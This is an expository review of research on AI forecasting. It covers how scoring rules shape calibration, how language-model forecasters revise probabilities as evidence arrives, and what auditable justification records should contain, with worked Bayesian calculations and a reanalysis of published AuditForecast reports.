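Every strictly proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it states the probability it believes, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues describe a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being correct. If the true probability is 80%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward about twice as much as stating 70%. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. In the paper's experiments, models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalized less. Developers can therefore use such a reward to encourage caution when overconfidence would do more harm.

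Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about real events in the news, changing only the scoring rule, and tested them on 965 others. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.110. Training with the Brier score reduced these to 0.165 and 0.057, while the logarithmic score gave almost the same Brier score but a lower ECE, 0.043. A rule most sensitive to forecasts near 50% left the ECE at 0.095. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many of the forecasts that needed correcting were well below that range.

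Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance. Recalibrating the untrained model might also have achieved much of the improvement. Its ECE of 0.110 means that miscalibration added at least 0.110², or 0.012, to its Brier score, so perfect recalibration would have recovered more than half of the 0.021 gain. Discrimination improved less. In the best case, the chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't rose from 72.5% to 75.1%.

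Implementation details can also weaken a scoring rule's guarantee that honest forecasts score best on average. Developers often put a floor under the probabilities used in the logarithmic score, because a forecast of 0% for an event that happens would otherwise earn an infinite penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with a floor at 0.1%, a model whose actual estimate is below 0.1% scores better on average by forecasting 0%. The Brier score needs no floor because its worst penalty is 1.

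### Trained forecasters on unfamiliar questions

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems that future work must solve. Dai and colleagues saw this problem when they tested a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers had trained on event outcomes with the logarithmic score. On Metaculus and Polymarket questions, its Brier score of 0.137 and ECE of 0.046 were about as good as those of the original model after isotonic regression. But on Kalshi questions, its Brier score was 0.258 and its ECE was 0.159, both worse than the original model's uncorrected results.

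A smaller forecaster, OpenForecaster-8B, transferred better. It was trained mostly on open-ended questions from news articles, with rewards that combined accuracy and the Brier score. On Kalshi, its ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.116 for the model it was based on. Both trained forecasters still did worse on Kalshi than their original models did with the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which wasn't trained on Kalshi questions either.

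## How AI forecasters revise a probability when evidence arrives

Most of the results so far concern a single probability for each question. But a forecaster who follows a question for months has to revise that probability as news comes in. A good first forecast can become a bad one if the forecaster ignores important news or counts the same news twice.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

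odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose a forecaster gives two companies a 20% chance of announcing a merger this month, or odds of 0.25. A newspaper then reports that their boards have met. If such a report is three times more likely when a merger is coming than when one is not, the odds triple to 0.75 and the probability rises to 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.

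The next day, a second newspaper carries the story. If its reporter had a separate, equally reliable source, the forecaster should multiply the odds by three again, which gives odds of 2.25 and a probability of 69%. But if the second newspaper copied the first, its report adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 43%. Raising it to 69% would count the same evidence twice. The calculation doesn't show whether the reports are independent, so the forecaster has to know where the second one came from.

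Evidence of a given strength moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises 50% to 75% but raises 95% only to 98.3%. A small revision to an extreme forecast therefore doesn't show that the forecaster gave the evidence too little weight.

### Reports that share a source

Many reports are only partly independent of one another. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses artificial problems in which a program can calculate the right answer for every degree of overlap. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. The table gives the value of three agreeing reports from one source and the probability they justify for a forecaster who starts at 50%.

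| Correlation between reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. This is right for exact copies but discards evidence in every other case. When the errors were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly on all 744 problems, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct ones rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly produces an error of that size, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly exact. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction on only 165 of the problems, yet its answers improved. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the correlation was low and better when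 it was high.

These prompts stated the reliability of the reports and the correlation between them. News articles don't come with such figures, so a model that can do this calculation may still fail to notice that five articles rely on one press release. The prompt for the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* addresses this with a fictional example in which the agent leaves its probability unchanged because a new report is a syndicated copy of one it has already used. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may likewise provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

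### The direction and size of a revision

Models usually revise in the right direction when the evidence is simple. *Hearsay or Fact?* tested 15 model setups, which estimated the probability of an everyday statement with and without an extra sentence that made it more or less likely. Every setup's average revision was in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 setups, the average revision was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the extra sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something the model had learned. Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, but in seven setups the hearsay wording also produced more revisions in the wrong direction, which a lower weight alone wouldn't explain.

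The data don't include a correct size for these revisions, so they can't show whether the models revised their probabilities too much. EvolveCast, an earlier test on 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items, concluded that models tend to revise too little. But according to *Hearsay or Fact?*, EvolveCast's main text doesn't directly compare the size of the models' revisions with the size of human forecasters' revisions.

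### The martingale test

Researchers can look for errors in revisions without knowing how large any revision should be, because a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its next revision from its present belief. If it expects to say 30% tomorrow, it has reason to say 30% today. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

The average revision has to be zero, but rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the merger example, suppose the newspaper report has a 60% chance of appearing if a merger is coming and a 20% chance if not. The forecaster then puts the chance of the report at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. If it appears, the probability of a merger rises from 20% to 43%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 11%. A fall is more likely, but the possible rise is larger, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by likelihood, is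 exactly 20%.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They collected many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fitted a line:

revision = β₀ + M × earlier belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means high probabilities tend to fall relative to low ones, a sign of overreaction to new information.

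### Reasoning without new evidence

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model estimated the belief expressed in each reasoning step. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions, which means that a forecast of 80% rises by about two percentage points per step relative to a forecast of 20%. A prompt encouraging critical thinking hardly reduced the average score across all tasks.

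Moving away from 50% is not always harmful, because a model might be correcting an overly cautious first estimate. But setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. This doesn't establish the causal effect that He et al. claim, because it is a correlation across setups and some other factor could worsen both scores. The pattern disappeared when two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions. Twelve of those 18 scores were negative, and none was significantly different from zero.

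A model's earlier answers can shift the probabilities it assigns, even when those answers contain no argument. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Seeding the prompt with answers from separate runs greatly reduced the drift. The later probabilities were more consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct.

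### Overreaction to experimental results

The study by He and colleagues covered only the models' internal reasoning and left new outside evidence to future work. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as they searched for the best protein variant, chemical reaction or similar target. In each of ten rounds, the models chose a small batch of experiments and then saw the results. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination.

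All five models overreacted to new evidence on every dataset in the analysis. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones, as if a few measurements had replaced most of their prior information. The researchers conclude that their data rule out entrenchment in this setting.

They also found that random measurement errors bias the original martingale test. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but the program estimating it gives 70% in one round and 60% in the next. The belief appears to have started high and then fallen, so such errors push the slope below zero. Their correction estimates the slope using the reading from one round earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the two readings being compared. In a simulation, the correction changed a perfectly rational agent's score from −0.035 to 0.002.

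This bias makes a model appear to overreact, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. If the errors were independent, the true entrenchment was somewhat greater than they reported. The slightly negative scores from their forecasting debates, however, may be due only to noise in the readings.

Akke and colleagues' second test compares how much a forecaster's belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p). A rational forecaster's squared revisions must on average equal the fall in this quantity, and in the merger example both are 0.020. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, again after a correction for noise.

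### Clinging to an answer and giving in to advice

The two errors can occur in the same model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy and let it answer again. They measured Gemma's confidence from token probabilities. The prompt included Gemma's first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

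The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the model could see its answer and received no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points higher than Bayes' rule justified. In a test with very easy questions, the model usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in place of its own, so it wasn't simply copying the earlier text.

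When the model could not see its first answer, it overreacted to opposing advice. Its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have when the advice disagreed, but rose only about 10% too much when the advice agreed. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7, which gives 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take the model to 37% and reverse its answer. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-choice question, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

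### Debates in which both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models in 60 debates on public policy. After each of three speeches, each debater privately bet on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

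This rise in the average bet fails the martingale test in the simplest way, because it was predictable. The average rose from 50.0% to 57.1% even when each model debated a copy of itself and the prompt gave its chance of winning as exactly 50%. The prompt framed bets as amounts of money, so they may not be pure probabilities. Each debater also bet just after writing its own speech, before seeing the reply. That could explain the higher bets, but a rational debater would take into account that its opponent was writing a speech too.

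### Tools that overturn correct answers

In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared answers to difficult multiple-choice questions with and without access to Python or Wikipedia. Tools helped when a model started with low confidence in the correct answer and hurt when it started with high confidence. When their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, initially gave the correct answer a probability of at least 80%, using tools lowered that probability by an average of 15.5 percentage points.

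Very high probabilities have more room to fall than to rise, so the researchers checked whether chance could explain the drops. They kept the starting probabilities and randomly reassigned the revisions among questions. In this high-confidence group, the probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it in 16.3% of the real cases, compared with 5.5% after the shuffle. The model sometimes abandoned the correct answer even when the tool's output was right. In one case, the correct option combined two expressions and Python confirmed that they were equal, but the model still switched, with 99% confidence, to an option containing only the number.

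The study also examined wrong answers that the model gave after using tools, where the evidence contradicted the answer or was irrelevant to it. The model assigned a probability of at least 80% to 98.2% of these answers. The figure covers the model's final answers, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model stuck to its original ones. In some cases the model may have kept an earlier mistake, while in others it had abandoned a correct answer and become sure of the new one.

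The wording of a prompt also affects whether a misleading clue changes a model's answer. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues that had overturned confident, correct answers and presented each one again with different wording, without running any tool. Averaged over three models, a clue overturned the answer 69% of the time when the prompt asked for reflection and 50% of the time when it presented the clue as a tool result. Adding a warning that limited the tool's authority reduced the latter rate to 19%.

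### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from whether the models received new outside information. The models in the Martingale Score study had only their own reasoning, and they moved further toward their initial views. The biochemistry models received new measurements and overreacted to them. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because one model made both errors on the same questions, depending on what was in its prompt.

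A model's earlier position also affects how it revises a probability. Gemma became more confident when it could see its first answer, and the debaters had to argue for an assigned side. Debate is therefore a poor guide to how a model would update a forecast it had no reason to defend.

The strength of the evidence may also matter. Akke and colleagues cite earlier experiments with drawn cards in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. Language models in those experiments also overreacted to weak signals. A few noisy laboratory results are weak signals, and so are most news articles about an event months away.

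The studies also measured belief differently, using token probabilities, private bets or another model's reading of the reasoning, and most tested models that newer ones have since replaced. None varied both the visibility of earlier forecasts and the strength of the news on the same set of forecasting questions. An agent that can see its old forecast while searching for news meets the conditions for both errors.

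### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), is designed to make revision more orderly. At each step it updates a written belief state, which holds the probability and the evidence behind it, and adds a sentence explaining the change. The design imitates Bayesian updating, but the language model writes each new probability without using a formula to calculate it from the previous one.

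Murphy gives a trace of an agent forecasting whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming in January. The agent started at 50%. Its first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and it dropped to 5%. It then looked up a page on the site, considered Trump's order and Google Maps' new label, and rose to 65%. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches. Just before submitting, it reasoned that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and lowered its forecast to 28%. The site didn't make the change in time.

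The jump from 5% to 65% requires a likelihood ratio of about 35. An order that was already part of the question's background is unlikely to be such strong evidence, so either the 5% or the 65% was probably an overreaction. The last revision implies a ratio of about 5 to 1 against the event, although the agent was reconsidering information it already had. The squared revisions add up to 0.70, whereas the sum for a rational forecaster starting at 50% can't exceed 0.25 on average. A single trace can exceed that by chance, but repeating the calculation over many traces would test whether the agent overreacts.

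Murphy chose this trace from five attempts at the question because it included something the other four had missed. The five forecasts averaged 57%. As with other systems that average repeated runs, the final number can obscure a good argument that appears in only one run.

Murphy tested the value of the written belief state by running the same agent with and without it on 400 past ForecastBench questions. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

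| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The gains for the two Gemini models came almost entirely from market questions, where the prompt included the market price. On those questions, the price alone scored 81.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the belief state and 84.2 with it. Without the belief state, its searches had therefore made its forecasts worse than the market price, and about half of its improvement may have come from no longer moving away from that price for bad reasons. Consistent with this, repeated runs of both Gemini models agreed much more closely when they kept a belief state, while those of GPT-5.4 did not. Murphy says it is unknown why the models differed, and that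 better search queries could also have contributed.

A smaller test compared two versions of the agent to see whether it needs more than its latest summary. One kept the full search history, and the other received only the current belief state and the newest result. The version with less memory scored 75.12 against 72.72, but the interval for the difference includes zero (−0.17 to 4.36), so it may be no better.

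### When the model supplies the likelihood ratios

If models revise erratically, an obvious alternative is to have them judge only the evidence and let Bayes' rule calculate the probability. Murphy tested this on 80 questions, using the evidence that the agent had already gathered. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The program added 0.5 to each rating, divided the first by the second, and used the result as a likelihood ratio:

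log-odds after = log-odds before + α × Σ ln(likelihood ratio)

The factor α reduces the weight of each result to allow for overlap between them. If the ratings are 8 and 3, the ratio is 8.5 / 3.5, or 2.4. Applied in full, this ratio would raise a 20% forecast to 38%, but with α at 0.35 it raises the forecast only to 25%.

The best version of this method scored 65.73 on the Brier Index, better than the starting probabilities (63.08) but worse than the model's own revisions (70.38). Its expected calibration error was also worse than that of the model's own revisions, at 0.103 compared with 0.083. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, which should have favored the explicit method. In one version the best value of α was zero, so the program did best by ignoring the ratings. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio gave even worse results, because the ratios were too large and often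 in the wrong direction.

A typicality rating is only a substitute for a likelihood, and a single α can't distinguish an independent report from a copy, so this result isn't evidence against Bayes' rule itself. Shao and colleagues' best models could combine reports almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the reliabilities and correlations. In real forecasting, estimating those quantities seems to be harder than doing the calculation.

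### FutureSim and three months of news

The BLF experiments cover only the few minutes in which an agent researches one question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested revision over a longer period by replaying the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. Agents forecast 330 events drawn from Al Jazeera articles. They could search the news up to the simulated date, see the answers to questions that had resolved, and choose when to change a forecast. The questions were open-ended, so agents proposed up to five answers per question and gave each a probability.

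OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, but its top answer was right only about 25% of the time. Among its wrong final forecasts, 27.4% gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%, and 9.1% gave it at least 75%. Even a calibrated forecaster makes some confident mistakes, so the number of equally confident correct forecasts matters too. Across 330 questions, GPT 5.5 made about 23 wrong forecasts with at least 75% confidence. To be calibrated at that level, it would need at least 68 equally confident correct forecasts, but it made only about 82 correct forecasts in total, so it is much more likely to be overconfident than calibrated.

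The agents also had trouble recovering from bad initial forecasts. The researchers started every model with the initial forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. In this test, making no forecast scores zero, and anything worse scores below zero. After three months of news, and despite feedback that their scores were negative, all the models were still below zero. Several had finished above zero when they started from their own forecasts.

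Daily revisions still helped GPT 5.5, which reached an accuracy of 24.8%, compared with 17.9% when no new articles arrived. But when it researched each question from scratch the day before resolution, with no earlier forecast, its accuracy was 31.2%. Part of that advantage probably came from working on one question at a time instead of managing hundreds. Even so, periodically having the agent make a fresh forecast without seeing its old one would be a simple check for anchoring.

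Goel and colleagues found a related problem when agents could save their reasons and lessons in files and reread them weeks later. Some agents treated their own earlier guesses as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. This resembles double counting, because an agent can draw a conclusion from an article in January and then treat it in March as separate evidence for the same forecast.

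All three models tested without notes did worse, so removing the notes is not a solution. When searches turned up only weak or outdated evidence, agents with notes often kept a reasonable earlier probability, while those without notes were more likely to move toward a plausible but unsupported alternative. Notes that separated each piece of evidence and its source from the agent's conclusions might preserve this benefit and make old guesses easier to recognize, but FutureSim didn't test that format.

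## What a justification record contains and what can be recomputed from it

Unlike the notes the FutureSim agents wrote for themselves, a justification record is for other people, who need to find out what the forecaster knew, what it assumed and how it reached its probability. How much of this they can check depends largely on the form of the record.

### Prose, summaries and calculations

Most AI forecasts are free-form prose ending in a number. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reproduces reports from three "deep research" agents, which browse many web pages and write up their findings, on whether Apple shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The shares closed below $300. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research had forecast 75%, citing strong earnings, momentum and analysts' price targets and briefly warning of a possible pullback. The larger o3-deep-research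 listed five points in favor and three against, and forecast 45%. An open-source agent forecast 43%.

A reader can disagree with these reports but can't trace the probabilities to their causes. The 75% might come from giving too much weight to earnings, or from missing the previous day's close of $297.84, which that report doesn't mention. A reader can check one step in the o3 report, which assumes that daily price changes have a standard deviation of about 1% and puts the chance of the required 0.7% rise at 30–40%. With a normal distribution, the chance is about 24%.

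A structured summary separates the evidence for an event from the evidence against it. The belief state in Murphy's forecasting agent does this and also lists questions the agent identified as unresolved, but no rule connects these lists to the probability.

Adding numerical weights doesn't solve this problem. Cao and colleagues tested a format in which the agent listed its evidence, gave each item a weight and chose how to combine the weights. It almost always started at 50% and added or subtracted the weights, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. A reader can repeat that calculation, but the agent never justified the 50%. If the forecast is wrong, the reader can't tell whether the error came from the starting point or the weights.

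The record of a computed forecast contains the inputs and the rule that turns them into a probability, so a reader can change an input and see how far the forecast moves. *AlphaBet* lets an agent submit a short Python program that calculates its forecast. Cao and colleagues' system, AuditForecast, combines a base probability with numerical adjustments.

In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have an agent revise a statistical model's forecast of ticket sales on one Chinese air route. The agent can't overwrite the baseline forecast, and it logs every change with its dates, reason, evidence and confidence. Because the baseline is preserved, the researchers could measure the effect of the changes, which reduced the average percentage error over the Spring Festival holiday from 263% to 33%. The log also shows that the agent revised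 the forecast for only the last day of the three-day Qingming holiday, which may be an omission.

### The fields an auditor needs

Each field in a record helps an auditor find particular errors.

| Field | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Question and resolution rules | Forecasting the wrong event, such as a share price touching $300 instead of closing above it |
| Time of the forecast | Leakage, or information that was already out of date |
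| Model version, prompt and tools | Applying a recalibration rule fitted to a different system |
| Sources as retrieved | Misread pages, copied reports, and text that someone changed later |
| Base rate and its derivation | Unsuitable comparison cases or faulty arithmetic |
| Assumptions | A forecast that depends on something unlikely |
| Each revision and its reason | Counting evidence twice, or reacting too strongly to it |
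| Calculated and submitted probability | Limits or corrections applied after the reasoning |

The time matters even within a day. The open-source agent's report on Apple includes an unconfirmed price of about $299.85 on May 19, while AuditForecast used an overnight price of $296.71. The agents may have run hours apart, and if so, their forecasts aren't directly comparable.

The record needs to include the retrieved text, not just a link, because a web page can change. Storing the text also lets someone check later for leakage, which is information from after the forecast date. Murphy had a second model examine the search results his agent had kept, and it flagged leakage in 1.5% of them.

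Researchers often leave out details of the system itself. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which omitted the agent's scaffold, meaning the prompts and code that organize its work. Without the scaffold, nobody can rerun the same forecaster, even with the same model.

The last field in the table matters because the submitted number can differ from the one the reasoning supports. *AlphaBet* limits its programs' yes-or-no forecasts to between 5% and 95%, so a calculation that gives 99% becomes a forecast of 95%. A forecast can also have no reasoning behind it. When Murphy tested Kimi K2.5 without a belief state, the model submitted an answer on only 6.2% of market questions, and the system recorded the failed runs as 50%. An auditor who saw only the probabilities would mistake these for real forecasts of 50%.

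AuditForecast's output format has fields for a search summary, the base probability and each adjustment, but none for the model version, the exact time or the original text of the sources. The prompt contains the question, resolution rules and date. A complete record therefore has to include material from outside the agent's report.

### Storing forecasts before the outcome

A forecaster who can edit a record after the question resolves can change the probability, or keep it and improve the reasons. The simplest protection is for someone else to store the record before the outcome is known.

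*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a system that doesn't rely on a trusted record keeper. Before a deadline, each agent publishes a hash of its probabilities combined with a secret random value. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. After the deadline, the agent reveals the probabilities and the secret value, and a program on a public blockchain checks that they produce the same hash. This keeps other agents from copying the forecasts before the deadline and the agent from changing them afterwards. Without the secret value, a rival could guess likely probabilities and test them against the hash. The paper's scores come from a simulation, so they don't measure how well real agents forecast.

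This hash covers the probabilities but not the reasons. Agents can upload their reasoning traces separately, but the commitment doesn't prove that a trace existed before the deadline. Including a hash of the full justification record would fix this.

Forecasters also have to keep every forecast, because deleting failures can make a badly calibrated forecaster look good. The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave 50 events a 90% chance, and 40 of them happened. If five of the ten failures were deleted, 40 of the remaining 45 events, or 89%, would have happened, and the overconfidence would be almost invisible. Forecasters have to keep every revision too, because someone who stores only the last one can be wrong for months, move to 99% the day before resolution, and appear to have been right.

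Anyone can open several accounts on Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system and advertise only the best record, without altering it. Their statement that agents can't report results selectively therefore holds only for a single account. If an operator enters 20 agents that guess at random on ten questions with even odds, each has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, and the chance that at least one of them does so is about 67%. Preventing this requires linking all the accounts that one operator controls.

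### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

AuditForecast is a set of instructions and an output format for a single agent that can search the web and run code. It works in three stages.

The agent first estimates the base probability, the chance of the event if things continue as expected. It looks up the current situation, chooses a quantitative model if one is suitable, and searches for the model's inputs. For a share price, the model is usually a formula based on the current price and how much it tends to vary. If no model is suitable, the agent estimates the probability from its general reading of the situation.

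Next, the agent looks for factors that could change the outcome but are missing from the base model. Each factor must pass two checks. In the scope check, the agent determines whether the base probability already reflects the factor. In the independence check, it determines whether two factors have the same underlying cause, and if they do, it merges them or drops one.

Finally, the agent gives each factor an odds multiplier, which is its estimate of the likelihood ratio, and applies Bayes' rule:

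final odds = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Here p₀ is the base probability and LR₁ to LRₙ are the multipliers. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of winning a contract, based on its past bids. The agent finds that a competitor has withdrawn (multiplier 1.5) and that the buyer has cut its budget (multiplier 0.8). The base odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.5 and 0.8 gives odds of 0.514, or a probability of about 34%.

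A reader who doubts that the competitor has withdrawn can remove that factor, and the forecast falls to 26%. Removing the budget cut instead raises it to 39%. If the company's true record justifies a starting estimate of only 20%, the same multipliers give 23%. The calculation shows how much each disagreement changes the forecast, but not which side is right.

### Rerunning three published forecasts

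The value of a justification record depends on whether readers can repeat its calculations. Cao and colleagues publish three complete AuditForecast reports, which differ a good deal in how much can be recomputed.

The Apple forecast is the easiest to reproduce. The agent started from the overnight price of $296.71 and estimated that a typical daily movement was 1.53%, by averaging a figure from recent prices and one from option prices. The required rise was 0.72 standard deviations:

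z = ln(300 / 296.71) / 0.0153 = 0.72

In a normal distribution, a larger rise has a probability of 23.6%. The agent then applied multipliers of 0.85 for weak stock index futures, 0.78 for the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for strong company results. This gives 18.6%, which matches the record. Using either volatility figure alone gives a base probability of 23% or 24%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

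Rerunning the calculation also shows that the agent probably counted the market's weakness twice. Apple's overnight price was already 0.38% below the previous close. In the record, S&P 500 futures were down 0.30% and Apple's beta, its usual sensitivity to the market, was 1.06, so the market's weakness would explain a fall of about 0.32%. The agent took the futures prices an hour before the share price, so the base probability already included most of this news, and the multiplier of 0.85 counted it again. Without that multiplier, the forecast is 21%. The agent's scope check missed this because it covered only whether the formula assumed a trend, not what had already moved the price.

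Another forecast asked whether Seattle would beat St. Louis at baseball. The record gives the teams' win rates, w₁ = 0.423 and w₂ = 0.583, and this formula:

p₀ = w₁(1 − w₂) / [w₁(1 − w₂) + (1 − w₁)w₂]

The record gives the result as 47%, but the formula gives 34%. The record mentions moving the win rates toward 50% because the season had just started, but doesn't state by how much. Reaching 47% requires removing about four-fifths of each team's distance from 50%. That may be reasonable after about 25 games, but a reader can't tell whether the agent calculated the adjustment or chose the answer directly. With the same multipliers, a base of 47% leads to a final forecast of 56% and a base of 34% leads to 43%, so the adjustment changes which team is the favorite. Seattle won, but one win doesn't show which calculation was right.

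The remaining report is about whether a singer would have more than 206 million streams in a week. The agent estimated weekly Spotify streams at 149 million and total streams at 1.45 to 1.55 times that, or 216–231 million. It then gave a 72% chance of exceeding 206 million, citing "moderate variance". Assuming a normal distribution centered on the midpoint of the range, 72% implies a standard deviation of about 30 million streams. The record doesn't include this standard deviation, although the probability depends on it.

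Readers can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but they can examine the agent's judgments only by running the agent again. Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast five times on 50 questions. With GPT-5.4, the final probabilities had an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. When similar factors appeared in different runs, their multipliers pointed in the same direction in 86% of cases.

### Accuracy on live questions

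Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast in April and May 2026 on questions that resolved within a week of the forecast. They compared it with an ordinary search agent and with the market price at the time. The table gives Brier scores for GPT-5.4.

| Questions | Ordinary search | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, stocks | 0.1063 | 0.1265 | 0.0950 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.1599 | 0.1582 | 0.1257 |
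| Polymarket, sports | 0.2538 | 0.2540 | 0.2517 |
| Polymarket, all 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| Kalshi, all 220 | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |

AuditForecast did better than ordinary search with all three models tested. It beat the market price on Polymarket with each model, but on Kalshi only with GPT-5.4. The gains were largest for financial questions, where standard formulas exist. On Polymarket's sports questions, all three methods did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

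Beating these market prices is less impressive than it sounds. On the stock questions, the formula's base probability alone had a better Brier score than the market price, whichever of the main volatility figures the agent used. Traders probably weren't paying much attention to prices that a textbook formula could beat. The 562 questions also aren't independent, since forecasts about the same stock in the same week tend to be right or wrong together.

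To see which steps helped, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, but on only 37 Polymarket events.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Base probability only | 0.0802 |
| Adding and subtracting percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Model weighs the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

The full version did best, but a single forecast could account for much of any gap in the table. Changing one forecast from 20% to 40% for an event that doesn't happen raises the average by 0.003, and the largest gap is 0.006, so the order of the other versions means little.

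There is more direct evidence that the independence check changes the agent's behavior. In the 43% of events where the agent merged related factors, it kept an average of 1.12 factors with the check and 2.62 without it. Its total adjustment to the log-odds was 0.153 with the check and 0.244 without it. Two stronger language models used as auditors still found double counting in 5.8% and 8.7% of cases with the check, compared with 12.7% without it.

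### An audit by a model that knew the outcome

Cao and colleagues also used the records to check the factors behind GPT-5.4's stock forecasts. A language model searched the web to reconstruct what had happened between each forecast and its resolution, then compared each factor with those events. It rated 73% of the factors as having the right direction and 66% as having a reasonable size. It rated multipliers as too strong much more often than too weak. The forecasts included 74% of the relevant factors that were knowable at the time.

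One omission was news of a ceasefire with Iran, which drove a broad rise in the stock market. Only about half of the stock forecasts resolving on April 22 included it as a factor. The agent had often mentioned the news in its search summary, so in those cases the error came after the search. A record containing only the final factors would not have shown where the error occurred.

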